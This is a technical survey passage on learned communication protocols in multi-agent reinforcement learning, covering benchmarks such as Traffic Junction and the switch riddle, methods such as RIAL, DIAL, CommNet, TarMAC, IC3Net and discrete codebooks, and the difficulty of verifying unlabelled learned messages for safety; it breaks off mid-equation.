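# Learned communication between agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning: efficiency, brittleness, and safety in high-stakes use

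## What a learned communication protocol is

A learned communication protocol is a system of signals that a team of AI agents develops during training because exchanging the signals raises the team's score at some task. Nobody tells the agents what any signal means. Researchers also call this emergent communication. They study it as part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Much of the research is intended for drone swarms, mobile robots or self-driving vehicles.

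In this field, an agent is a program, such as the controller of one car or one robot arm, that observes part of its surroundings and chooses actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the outcome, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action, and today it is usually a neural network. Many tasks are partially observable, meaning that no single agent sees everything that matters. For example, a car nearing a crossing has no view of the road behind the corner building. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents have a reason to communicate only when a task has both several agents and partial observability. If every car could see the whole junction, messages about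 who is coming would add nothing.

### Traffic Junction

Much of the literature tests methods on a toy version of that crossing, called Traffic Junction. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) introduced it in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, together with a neural network called CommNet. Cars enter a 14×14 grid from four directions, with at most ten on the grid at once, and each follows a preassigned route through a four-way junction. At every step a car can advance one cell ("gas") or stay put ("brake"). It sees only the 3×3 block around it, but it can send messages to all the other cars. An episode lasts 40 steps and counts as a failure if two cars ever occupy the same cell.

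The team's reward at step $t$ is

$$r(t) = -10\,C^t - 0.01\sum_{i=1}^{N^t} d_i$$

where $C^t$ is the number of collisions at that step, $N^t$ the number of cars present and $d_i$ the number of steps since car $i$ arrived. The delay penalty grows as a car lingers. A car that sat still for an entire episode would cost the team about 8 points, so a collision, at 10, is only slightly worse than one car that never moves. The designers chose that exchange rate between crashes and delay, and training trades one against the other accordingly. Cars that collide also drive on as if nothing had happened.

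Later work uses easier and harder variants of the task. In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018), the easy version has two one-way roads on a 7×7 grid, while the hard one has four connected junctions and eight entry points with seven possible routes from each. That paper also penalizes each car for its own collisions and delay instead of pooling the penalties.

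In the original 2016 experiments, cars whose networks had a memory failed in 9.4% of episodes without messages and in 1.6% with CommNet. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) reports that communication makes little difference in both the medium and the hard version as long as cars can see one cell around them, because that gives them enough time to react. Its experiments needed denser traffic and more restricted vision before messages made a clear difference. The 2016 cars could also see one cell around them, so the two results are in tension. Perhaps the 2016 cars without messages were poorly trained, in which case part of the gain credited to communication came from a weak comparison.

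### The formal model

The standard model for such teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the version that Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, it consists of:

- a set of agents, and a set $S$ of states of the world;
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$ and a set of observations $O_i$;
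- a transition function giving the probability that the agents' joint action $a$ moves the world from state $s$ to state $s'$;
- an observation function giving the probability of what the agents see after that move;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, which yields one number for the whole team;
- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less.

In Traffic Junction, the state includes every car's position and route, and the joint action is the set of each car's choice of gas or brake. A single observation is often not enough to act on because it omits cars that have just left view but are still nearby. Each agent therefore acts on its history $\tau_i$, which consists of its own past observations and actions. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history.

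Communication adds one term. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, write the policy as

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_{-i})$$

where $m_{-i}$ stands for the messages that agent $i$ has received from the others. The team's aim stays the same, to make the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible.

That formula covers only the receiver. On the sender's side, each agent in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) outputs a pair $(a_i, m_i)$, a physical action and a message. The others receive the message one step later. It has no direct effect on the world, so it can raise the reward only by changing what some receiver does, which makes learning hard for a sender whose receivers have not yet learned to respond. CommNet's cars instead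 exchange two rounds of signals within a single step, before any of them moves. This is an optimistic assumption, because real radio links take time.

Models also differ in which agents receive messages from which others. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) place drones on a 20×20 grid. Each drone receives messages only from drones within eight cells, and every message is one of 128 codes. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) lets individual links change from moment to moment, so two agents may have different sets of messages at the same step.

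Nobody solves problems of realistic size exactly. By Amato's method of counting, if two agents each have two actions and two possible observations and act for five steps without messages, each agent has 31 observation histories and therefore $2^{31}$ deterministic policies, which gives the team $2^{62}$, or more than four quintillion. Researchers instead train neural networks step by step on sampled experience and accept that the resulting policies may not be the best possible.

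### Three meanings of "decentralised"

"Decentralised" usually means that no central controller picks the actions once the team is at work. Such teams are usually built by centralised training with decentralised execution. Designers train the agents together, and the learning algorithm may use information that no agent will have later, such as the true state or the teammates' policies. After training, each agent chooses its own actions using its observations and the messages it receives. Foerster and colleagues give the example of a group of robots that learn together in a simulator.

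Communication somewhat blurs the distinction between centralised and decentralised control. Amato describes fully centralised control as assuming fast, free and perfect communication, so a team with a reliable, high-bandwidth channel comes close to having a single controller. Sukhbaatar and colleagues treat CommNet as a single large network that maps all the agents' inputs to all their actions. A team without a central controller can still fail when one link drops, if its policies depend on the messages that link carries.

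"Decentralised" can also describe the training, but papers use the word inconsistently in this sense. *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026) reserves "fully decentralized" for controllers that share no information at all, in training or in use, which rules out messages. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, apply the same term to agents that pass their estimates of future reward to their neighbours throughout training. These agents keep their rewards private, but they all observe the global state and every agent's actions. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) also includes versions in which agents exchange network parameters while they learn. The paper's practical reason for decentralising training is that centralised training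 can be unfeasible with many agents or limited communication.

Finally, some authors mean that no fixed network determines who talks to whom. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the network changes over time. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review of 29 papers, distinguishes links that designers set in advance, links that depend on distance, and links that the agents learn to form. Agents can have a fixed or a changing network whether they were trained centrally in a simulator or learned separately.

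### Two meanings of "learned from data"

The training data usually come from the agents' own trial and error. Because the agents start out acting more or less at random, they nearly always practice in a simulator. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained theirs for about 8.6 million episodes.

The other source is recorded logs. *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) provides a repository of recordings covering more than 80 combinations of environment, scenario and data quality. *TACTIC* (2025) uses both sources, training the communication mechanism on recorded episodes and then the policies by interaction. Logs cannot show how a receiver would have reacted to a message that no agent sent.

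The recordings used to learn a protocol can come from simulation, and the recorded agents need not be competent. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its protocol from an initial dataset of simulated combat. When the researchers replaced that dataset with recordings of agents acting at random, the win rate fell from 96.2% to 95.7% in one scenario and from 75.2% to 74.3% in another. These differences are smaller than the reported spread between runs. So the protocol did not depend on good recordings, but the experiment leaves open how well the method would work with logs from real vehicles or factories.

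### Learned and engineered protocols

In an engineered protocol, people fix the meaning of each message in advance. A standard safety message between vehicles has named fields for position, speed, heading and braking, and any receiver built to the standard can interpret it. In robot soccer, a simpler case, designers have each robot report its position and its distance from the ball. A CommNet car, by contrast, transmits a vector of 50 unnamed numbers. Any meaning the vector has comes from how the trained receivers respond to it.

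Even a very simple learned protocol is arbitrary. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) simulate an aerial observer that sees which of four sectors holds a goal and a ground vehicle that has to drive there. The observer can send one of four symbols, or 2 bits, per decision. An engineer would assign one symbol to each sector. Training may settle on any of the 24 ways to do this, and because they all work equally well, chance largely decides which one. Teams from separate training runs should therefore misread each other, and Chauhan and Bera found that they do.

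A protocol, whether designed by people or learned in training, determines when to send a message, whom to send it to, what it contains, and how the receiver uses it. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022) divide the design into nine dimensions in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, and their survey shows that most systems combine engineered and learned parts. In CommNet's basic form, for example, the designers specify that every car broadcasts at every step and that the receiver averages the incoming messages. Training determines only what the cars send and how they respond.

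Other systems leave more of the protocol to learning. In IC3Net, as Amato describes it, agents learn a gate that opens or closes their communication channel. In Variance Based Control, an agent asks for information only when its two best actions are close in value. TarMAC attaches a learned signature to each message so that receivers can give more weight to the messages relevant to them. Learned timing can roughly match what an engineer would have specified. In *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, cars in the Traffic Junction task communicated mostly while approaching and crossing a junction and less once they were past it.

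Most protocols were engineered until about ten years ago. Foerster and colleagues named only two earlier attempts to learn the content of messages in cooperative tasks. Giles and Jim evolved protocols in 2002, and in 2008 Kasai and colleagues used tabular learning, which stores a separate value for each situation and action. Both worked on small predator-and-prey games. Sukhbaatar and colleagues list a few more attempts of the same kind. These two groups introduced deep learning to the problem in 2016, Foerster's with the training methods RIAL and DIAL and Sukhbaatar's with CommNet. Since then, researchers have mostly worked on making communication selective, through gates, attention and graphs of who talks to whom. More recently, some systems have exchanged natural language instead of numbers. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a paper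 on smart manufacturing, lists as a practical benefit that a human supervisor can read such messages without decoding them.

### Why learn a protocol, and why that raises a safety question

The usual reason for learning a protocol is limited bandwidth. Wireless links are narrow and noisy, so Pina and colleagues argue that agents should learn to fit the important information into messages that can get through. But people can design short messages too, and the four-symbol table above is as short as the learned version. Learning has a real advantage only where nobody knows beforehand which facts a teammate will need. Even then, Pina and colleagues warn that poor messages may overload the receiving networks and make the team perform worse.

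The other motive is to handle situations that designers did not foresee. Wittner calls static, predefined messages insufficient for the changing, high-dimensional settings of reinforcement learning. That may be right, but training in a simulator covers only what the simulator's designers put in. The evidence in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* is encouraging but modest. Swapping the starting positions lowered the win rate from 75.2% to 73.4%, and reducing visibility lowered it to 74.2%. The paper calls these changes moderate.

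Learned messages are hard to check for safety because their components have no names. If a vehicle's speed field reads 50 km/h while the vehicle is doing 80, an engineer can tell that the message is false and trace the fault. Nobody can check a vector of 50 unnamed numbers this way until they have worked out what the receivers do with it. Good average scores don't establish safety either, since a collision in 1.6% of episodes is a good benchmark result but would be intolerable at a real junction. According to Farooq and Iqbal, drone swarms and vehicle fleets demand formal guarantees, which neural policies do not come with. Verifying a single neural network is already computationally hard, and every extra agent multiplies the situations to check. Five drones on Farooq and Iqbal's 20×20 grid have about ten trillion joint positions, not counting velocities or messages.

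## How agents learn what to send

The numbers in a learned message get their meaning during training, so the training method affects how good a protocol can become and what information designers need to produce it. Most later work builds on two methods that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2016. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), a sender learns about a message only from the reward the team later collects. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the training software also calculates how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's error and adjusts the sender accordingly.

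### RIAL: a message as one more action

RIAL builds on Q-learning. An agent that uses Q-learning keeps an estimate, written $Q$, of the total reward it can expect if it takes a given action now and acts well from then on. After each step it compares that estimate with a better-informed one,

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(\text{next situation}, u')$$

which adds the reward it has just received to the best value it expects from the next situation. The squared difference between $y_t$ and $Q$ is the error, and training adjusts the agent's neural network to make it smaller.

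In RIAL, agent $a$ computes

$$Q^a(o_t^a,\; m_{t-1}^{a'},\; h_{t-1}^a,\; u)$$

from its current observation $o$, the last message $m$ from another agent $a'$, and a memory $h$ of earlier steps. It values each possible message in the same way as each possible physical action $u$. The network has separate outputs for actions and messages, which keeps it small. With 4 actions and 16 messages, for example, it needs 20 outputs, while a network that valued every combination would need 64. The agent normally picks the action and the message with the highest values, but 5% of the time it picks at random, so that it keeps exploring.

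Ordinary deep Q-learning stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. Foerster and colleagues switched this off, because experience with a teammate that has since changed its behaviour can mislead the learner. They also tried both training a separate network for each agent and sharing one set of parameters among all agents. With shared parameters, each agent receives its own index number as an extra input, which lets the agents behave differently. Sharing leaves fewer parameters to learn and speeds up training.

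The sender in RIAL gets no feedback from the receiver, so it may abandon a useful message before the receiver has learned to act on it.

### DIAL: the receiver's error corrects the sender

During training, DIAL replaces the message with a direct connection between the two agents' networks. The sender outputs a real number $m$, and the receiver's network takes it in like any other input. The team now forms one long chain of calculations. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how much each parameter of a network contributed to an error, can therefore run from the receiver back into the sender. Training changes the sender's parameters $\theta$ against the direction of

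$$\frac{\partial(\text{receiver's error})}{\partial \hat m}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat m}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\hat m$ is the message as it arrives. Suppose a car near a junction receives 0.4 and overrates the value of driving on. If a larger number would have lowered its estimate, the first factor is negative, and the sender learns to output a larger number in that situation. With RIAL, the sender would have learned only that the reward was poor. A message can also affect later steps, because it influences what the receiver sends next. The algorithm adds up these effects by working backwards from the end of the episode.

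The tasks allow only discrete messages, in the simplest case a single bit, so the agents need a way to turn their numbers into bits after training. DIAL does this with a component called the discretise/regularise unit:

$$\text{DRU}(m)=\begin{cases}\text{Logistic}(\mathcal N(m,\sigma)) & \text{in training}\\[2pt] 1 \text{ if } m>0,\ \text{otherwise } 0 & \text{in use}\end{cases}$$

During training, the unit adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $m$ and passes the result through the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In use, it only checks whether $m$ is above 0.

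Noise is added to the sender's output because a real number can carry much more than one bit. Without noise, a sender could learn to use 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for four situations, which rounding would later merge into two. Foerster and colleagues usually set the noise level $\sigma$ to 2. An output of 0.5 then typically arrives as anything from 0.18 to 0.92, which is of little use to the receiver, while an output of 6 typically arrives between 0.98 and 1. Senders therefore learn to use the extremes, where rounding loses almost no information. The researchers calculated that only about two values, or one bit, can be told apart through this much noise. They also found that training did not succeed without the noise.

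### The switch riddle

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden picks one prisoner at random and takes him to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on, may flip the switch, and may announce that everyone has now visited the room. If the announcement is correct, all the prisoners go free. If it is false, they are all killed. The prisoners can communicate only through the light.

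In the simulation, each prisoner is an agent, and the light is a one-bit message that only the next visitor receives. The team scores 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a false one, and 0 if nobody makes one within $4n-6$ days, where $n$ is the number of prisoners. With three prisoners, the limit is six days. Six random draws include all three prisoners only about 74% of the time, so even a perfect protocol often scores 0.

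To see what a DIAL team of three had learned, the researchers sampled 1,000 episodes and summarised the agents' behaviour as a decision tree. From the third day on, a visitor needs to know only whether one or two different prisoners have come before, because a third would already have ended the game. The agents used "on" for one earlier visitor and "off" for two. That code implies the following play:

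- On day 1, the visitor leaves the light on.
- On day 2, a new visitor turns it off, and a returning one leaves it on.
- From day 3, a returning prisoner changes nothing. A first-time visitor who finds the light on turns it off, and one who finds it off makes the announcement.

Suppose the warden picks B, B, A, B and C. The light stays on for two days, A turns it off on day 3, and B leaves it off on day 4. On day 5, C enters for the first time, finds the light off, and announces that everyone has visited. One bit is enough because the prisoners also remember their own visits. An engineer could not improve on this protocol, since the announcement always comes on the day the last prisoner arrives.

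With three prisoners, all four variants (RIAL and DIAL, each with and without shared parameters) learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes and did far better than agents that could not communicate. DIAL with shared parameters got there much sooner than RIAL. With four prisoners, a simple count of earlier visitors no longer fits into one bit, and the variants' results differed more. DIAL with shared parameters did best, and DIAL without sharing performed about as well as RIAL with sharing. RIAL without sharing, which gives agents neither a common network nor gradients from their receivers, did no better than having no communication.

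The gap between RIAL and DIAL was wider in a game with handwritten digits. Two agents each see an image of a digit and must name the other's digit at the end of five steps, sending one bit per step. The last bit arrives too late to help, which leaves four bits, enough for 16 possibilities. DIAL's agents learned a binary code for the ten digits, while RIAL's learned nothing useful. In a shortened version with only one usable bit, the noise ($\sigma=0.5$) was too weak to stop DIAL's agents from learning to pack extra information into the number they sent. Once the unit rounded their messages, that information was lost, and the agents kept only about 70% of their training performance.

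Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared the two ways of learning in Traffic Junction. Cars that learned discrete symbols from reward failed in 8.4% of episodes, only slightly less often than cars that did not communicate (9.4%). CommNet's cars, which learned by backpropagation, failed in 1.6%. The learning method may not explain the whole gap, because CommNet's vector of 50 numbers can also hold much more than one symbol. Still, most researchers have chosen to pass gradients between agents, as 22 of the 32 methods that Zhu and colleagues classify do. The other 10 learn communication through a separate reinforcement procedure.

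### Averages, attention and gates

Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025), in *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the later systems with one scheme. Each agent encodes its internal state as a message, the system determines which agents are connected, and each receiver combines the messages it gets. The agents may repeat this for several rounds before they act. The main families of systems differ in which of these steps are learned.

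CommNet has the simplest rule for combining messages. Each agent has an internal state $h_j$, a vector that summarises what it knows, and receives the average of the other agents' states:

$$c_j=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}h_{j'},\qquad h_j^{\text{new}}=f(h_j,c_j)$$

Here $J$ is the number of agents and $f$ is a neural network that they all share. An average does not depend on the order of the agents and works for any number of them, so cars can come and go. Sukhbaatar and colleagues demonstrated CommNet on a game with five levers. The game draws five agents at random from a pool of 500. Each knows only its own identity number, and the team scores by how many different levers it pulls. CommNet's agents, trained by reward, pulled 94% of the levers, and silent agents pulled 59%. The silent agents' score is strangely low, since five agents that choose at random pull 67% of the levers on average,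 by a formula that *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives for the same game. The silent agents are therefore a poor baseline, though CommNet also scored well above random choice.

Averaging can dilute an urgent message. If one of ten cars has something urgent to report and the others send nothing, each receiver gets that car's signal at a ninth of its full strength.

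Das, Gervet and colleagues (2019), in *TarMAC*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one. Each message consists of a signature $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which carries the content. Receiver $j$ computes a query $q_j$ from its own internal state and gives more weight to messages whose signatures match it:

$$\alpha_{ji}=\frac{\exp(q_j\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_j\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad c_j=\sum_i \alpha_{ji}v_i$$

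where $d_k$ is the length of the signature, 16 numbers in most of the experiments. If three messages have matching scores of 3, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. In one experiment, four agents searched a picture for colours that the task had assigned to them. When agent 2 passed over a blue shape, agent 4, which had to find blue, began to give agent 2's messages a high weight, and it later reached its goal.

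The sender influences the attention weights through the signature, so TarMAC's agents learn whom a message is for as well as what it should contain. But every agent still broadcasts to all the others, so attention alone saves no bandwidth. TarMAC also needs a central critic, but only during training. This network estimates how well the team is doing from all the agents' internal states and actions.

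In a recent variant, *HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026), the receiver starts the exchange. It first picks a topic, such as one section of a computer network that the team is defending, and then a teammate to ask. The teammate returns the part of its own observation that concerns one item under that topic. The message is an unaltered piece of the sender's observation, so an engineer who knows the observation format can read it. Training determines only what to ask for, whom to ask and which item to return. The method requires observations that already divide into topics and items.

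IC3Net, the system in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, keeps CommNet's average and adds a gate to each sender:

$$c_j=\frac{1}{J-1}\,C\sum_{j'\neq j} g_{j'}\,h_{j'},\qquad g_{j'}\in\{0,1\}$$

where $C$ is a matrix that training adjusts. When $g_{j'}$ is 0, agent $j'$ contributes nothing. Because the gate is either open or shut, it gives no useful gradient. IC3Net trains it with REINFORCE, a method that makes a choice more likely when good rewards follow it and less likely when poor ones do. The content of the messages still improves through backpropagation.

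Agents learned to use the gate differently depending on whether they gained from each other's success. In a predator-and-prey game, cooperating predators kept their gates open nearly all the time, and the paper suggests fixing the gate open in such tasks. Competing predators transmitted while searching and stopped once they had reached the prey. The prey, trained alongside them, learned to send nothing. Cooperative agents with a gate therefore have little reason to save bandwidth unless they are penalized for sending.

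Zhu and colleagues describe two systems, ATOC and Gated-ACML, that train the gate in another way. Each compares the estimated value of an agent's action with and without communication. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system labels communication as worthwhile in that situation, and the gate learns to predict the label.

### Discrete codebooks

Digital radios send bits, and DIAL's threshold produces one bit for each number. A codebook instead lets agents send the index of a vector from a small stored set. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) proposes a version in which the sender turns its observation into a vector, finds the nearest of 16 stored vectors and sends that entry's index. The index takes 4 bits, while a vector of 64 numbers at 32-bit precision would take 2,048. Training gradually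 moves each stored vector towards the average of the vectors it stands in for, so the agents learn the codebook along with everything else. Farooq and Iqbal also use a gate and add two penalties on communication. With the penalties, traffic fell from 2,891 to 800 bits per episode.

Backpropagation gets no useful gradient from the nearest-entry lookup, because a small change in the sender's vector usually leaves the index unchanged and occasionally switches it to a different entry. Farooq and Iqbal use the usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, which passes the receiver's gradient back to the sender as though the original vector had arrived. This is only approximately correct. Li and colleagues' agents send the symbol with the highest score, but they also feed the scores into the sender's own action network, which gives the message-producing part of the network another way to learn.

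*Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that avoids the approximation. The sender and receiver generate the same random number $\epsilon$. The sender adds it to its signal $z$, rounds the sum to a bin of width $\delta$, and transmits the bin's number. The receiver takes the centre of that bin and subtracts $\epsilon$. With $z=0.30$, $\delta=0.25$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the sum is 0.35, which falls in the bin from 0.25 to 0.50. The receiver subtracts 0.05 from the centre, 0.375, and obtains 0.325. Over many random numbers, the result behaves exactly like $z$ plus independent noise. The gradient from the receiver's copy to the sender's signal is therefore exactly 1, even though only whole numbers crossed the channel. The method requires the sender and receiver to keep their random number generators synchronised.

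Larger signals take more bits in this scheme, so penalizing signal size teaches agents to vary how precisely they report something. In a test with six possible goals, the sender used an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal and about 16 for the rarest. Its overall average was 4.75 bits, although three bits are enough to number six goals.

Kapoor and colleagues added their method to IC3Net, TarMAC, two other systems and a plain Transformer, the general-purpose attention network behind today's language models. The Transformer matched or beat the specialised designs. If that holds more widely, how agents learn through the channel matters more than most architectural differences between the families.

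### Messages that predict

Some methods add a training goal for the messages themselves. A recent example is MARC, the system that Pina and colleagues propose. Each agent first encodes its observation as a draft message. It compares the draft with encodings of all the agents' histories, much as a TarMAC receiver compares a query with signatures, and forms its final message as a weighted sum,

$$m_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

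where $v_j$ is an encoding of agent $j$'s history. Since the sum covers all the agents, computing it outside a simulator would require them to exchange those encodings first. Receivers then combine the messages with their own observations to choose actions. During training, a central component merges the agents' separate $Q$ values into one value for the team, $Q_{tot}$. In the simplest version, it adds them up.

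What is new in MARC is an added loss term. A recurrent network, meaning one with a memory, receives the past observations and messages and predicts what agent $i$ will observe $p$ steps later. The prediction error over an episode of $T$ steps is

$$\mathcal L_m=\frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{t=1}^{T-p}\left\lVert o_i^{\,t+p}-\hat o_i^{\,t+p}\right\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat o$ is the prediction and $o$ is what the agent actually observed. The experiments use $p=1$. Training minimises this together with the usual Q-learning error:

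$$\mathcal L=(y_{tot}-Q_{tot})^2+\mathcal L_m$$

The sender thus has a reason to transmit informative messages even before any receiver has learned to use them.

Pina and colleagues justify the added term on the grounds that knowing past messages as well as past observations cannot increase uncertainty about the next observation. This holds for any signal, including a worthless one. Their test of the term is also indirect. In messages recorded during a successful episode of a StarCraft combat task, values stayed roughly between −4 and 4 with the term, compared with −10 and 10 without it. The differential entropy, a measure of how spread out the values are, fell from about 2.07 to 1.29, which they take as a sign of less ambiguous messages. But multiplying every message by 0.4 would also lower the differential entropy without making the messages less ambiguous, since a receiver could recover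 the originals by multiplying by 2.5. A comparison of win rates with and without the term would be stronger evidence.

The easiest things to predict may also be irrelevant to the task. Farooq and Iqbal instead use the team's reward as the target, adding a term that favours messages that help to predict it and discard the rest of the observation. Zhang and colleagues add terms that favour messages that are compact and differ between agents.

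| Method | What the agents learn about communication | What training needs |
|---|---|---|
| RIAL | Which symbol to send | The reward; agents can train separately |
| DIAL | Which bits to send | Gradients from receiver to sender |
| CommNet | Content only; receivers average everything | All agents trained as one network |
| TarMAC | Content and how much weight it gets | Gradients between agents and a central critic |
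| IC3Net | Content and when to send | Gradients for content, rewards for the gate |
| Codebook with gate | Content, when to send, and the dictionary | Approximate gradients and the team's reward |
| MARC | Content and how to weight histories | Gradients, a team value and each agent's next observation |

### Training without a central trainer

All the methods in the table except RIAL train the agents jointly. That is easy in a simulator, where one program runs the whole team, but much harder if the agents belong to different companies or keep learning after deployment. Joint training is still the norm. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) pools all the agents' observations during training, and Pina and colleagues leave decentralised training to future work. Zhu and colleagues list only 6 of their 32 methods under decentralised learning.

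*Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines decentralised training as restricting each agent to its own observations and possibly its own reward. Gradients then cannot pass from receiver to sender, and no critic can use information from the whole team. Each agent has to treat the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too. RIAL without shared parameters was the earliest deep-learning method of this kind, and its failure with four prisoners shows the drawback of training this way.

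*From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), a study of agents that forage together, uses a similar approach with a newer algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a policy can move in one update. Each agent treats messages as actions and learns independently, with no shared parameters or central critic. The researchers chose independent learning partly because it lets the agents develop different behaviour and ways of communicating.

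Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take the reward out of message learning altogether. Each agent $i$ maximises

$$J_i=\mathbb E\big[\log P_i(x_i\mid m)\big]-D_{KL}\big(Q_i(m_i\mid x_i)\,\|\,P(m_i)\big)$$

where $x_i$ is its observation, $m_i$ its own message and $m$ the set of everyone's messages. The first term is high when the agent can reconstruct its observation from the messages. The second is a penalty that grows as the agent's choice of symbols departs from a fixed distribution, which in the experiments gave every symbol the same probability. Each agent can calculate both terms from its own observation and the messages it has received.

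The sender therefore describes what it sees whether or not this increases its reward, and each receiver learns from its own reward how to use the description. This removes the problem that stalled RIAL, where a message brought no reward until another agent understood it. It also helps when agents have separate rewards and the sender gains nothing by sending. Yoshida and Taniguchi tested the method on two tasks, and in both it beat agents that treated messages as actions. But the tasks were tiny: in one, the state of the world was either "left" or "right" and only one agent could see it, so a complete description fits in one bit. With a camera image and a narrow radio link, a sender trained this way could use most of its bits on details that no receiver needs.

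In other work on decentralised training, agents share something other than task messages, such as the critic parameters in *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability* notes that even shared parameters could count as communication. Sharing parameters helps agents learn, but a car cannot use a neighbour's critic to find out what is behind the corner. There is little work from 2025 and 2026 on learning task messages without a central trainer, and the successes described here come from small simulated worlds.

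### Learning from recorded logs

With logs alone, RIAL could evaluate only messages that the recorded agents had exchanged, if any. But the logs contain each agent's observations, so software can still train messages on goals that don't depend on a receiver's reaction, such as reconstructing or predicting observations.

*TACTIC* takes this approach in its first stage, before its agents learn to act by trial and error. It adds two losses, reconstruction and dynamics. In its experiments, at least one of them was necessary, and using both worked best. The pre-trained mechanism helped most when there were many agents or when each could see only a short distance. Pre-training on recordings of random behaviour made the result only slightly worse, which makes sense if the mechanism learns how to describe situations and the agents learn later what to do in them.

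Designers could in principle train the receivers from the same log as well. They would compute the message each sender would have sent, add it to the receiver's recorded observation, and have the receiver learn which recorded actions turned out well. But the recorded agents acted without those messages. If no car in the log ever braked for traffic it could not see, the log has no example of how a car should respond to a warning.

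The quality of the recordings therefore matters more for learning actions than for learning descriptions. Research on learning policies from logs usually varies this quality deliberately. *B3C* (2025), one such method, is tested on simulated data of four grades: expert, medium, medium-replay and random. Work that combines learning from logs with learned messages is even scarcer than work on decentralised training. One of the few examples is *Efficient communication via self-supervised information aggregation for online and offline multi-agent reinforcement learning*, cited in *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *TACTIC* still needs new trials before its agents can act on the messages they receive, so even a company with years of vehicle or factory logs would need a simulator or live tests to finish the training.

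## What theory says about good messages and about finding them

RIAL stalled on the joint exploration problem. A sender gains nothing until a receiver acts on its messages, and a receiver has no reason to attend to messages that are still random. Theory helps to explain why this problem stops some learners completely. Other results describe what a good protocol looks like, regardless of how it is found.

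### Why small steps earn nothing

The switch riddle gives an idea of the size of the search. On any day, a prisoner is in his cell, in the room with the light on, or in the room with the light off. After $t$ days he can have any of $3^t$ histories, and for each one his policy must pick one of four combinations of light setting and announcement. With four prisoners the game lasts ten days, so one policy consists of

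$$3+3^2+\dots+3^{10}=88{,}572$$

separate choices. By the formula that Foerster and colleagues give, each prisoner has $4^{88{,}572}$ possible policies, a number with more than 53,000 digits, and the team of four has $4^{354{,}288}$. (A preprint of their paper gives the smaller number as the team's total, apparently because it omits the factor of four.)

Learners usually improve in small steps, so they can succeed even when the search space is large. But in communication, small steps may bring no reward. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) points out that a team is in equilibrium when the sender picks symbols at random and the receiver ignores them, because neither gains by changing alone. If the receiver has a single best action without messages, it should keep ignoring messages that are nearly random, so a slight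 regularity in the symbols would not be enough to break the equilibrium.

Suppose a road is clear 70% of the time, and a car scores 1 for driving on when it is clear or braking when it is blocked. Without messages the car should always drive on. Now a lookout starts sending a warning with probability $0.5+\varepsilon$ when the road is blocked and $0.5-\varepsilon$ when it is clear. The car should brake at a warning only if

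$$0.3\,(0.5+\varepsilon) > 0.7\,(0.5-\varepsilon),$$

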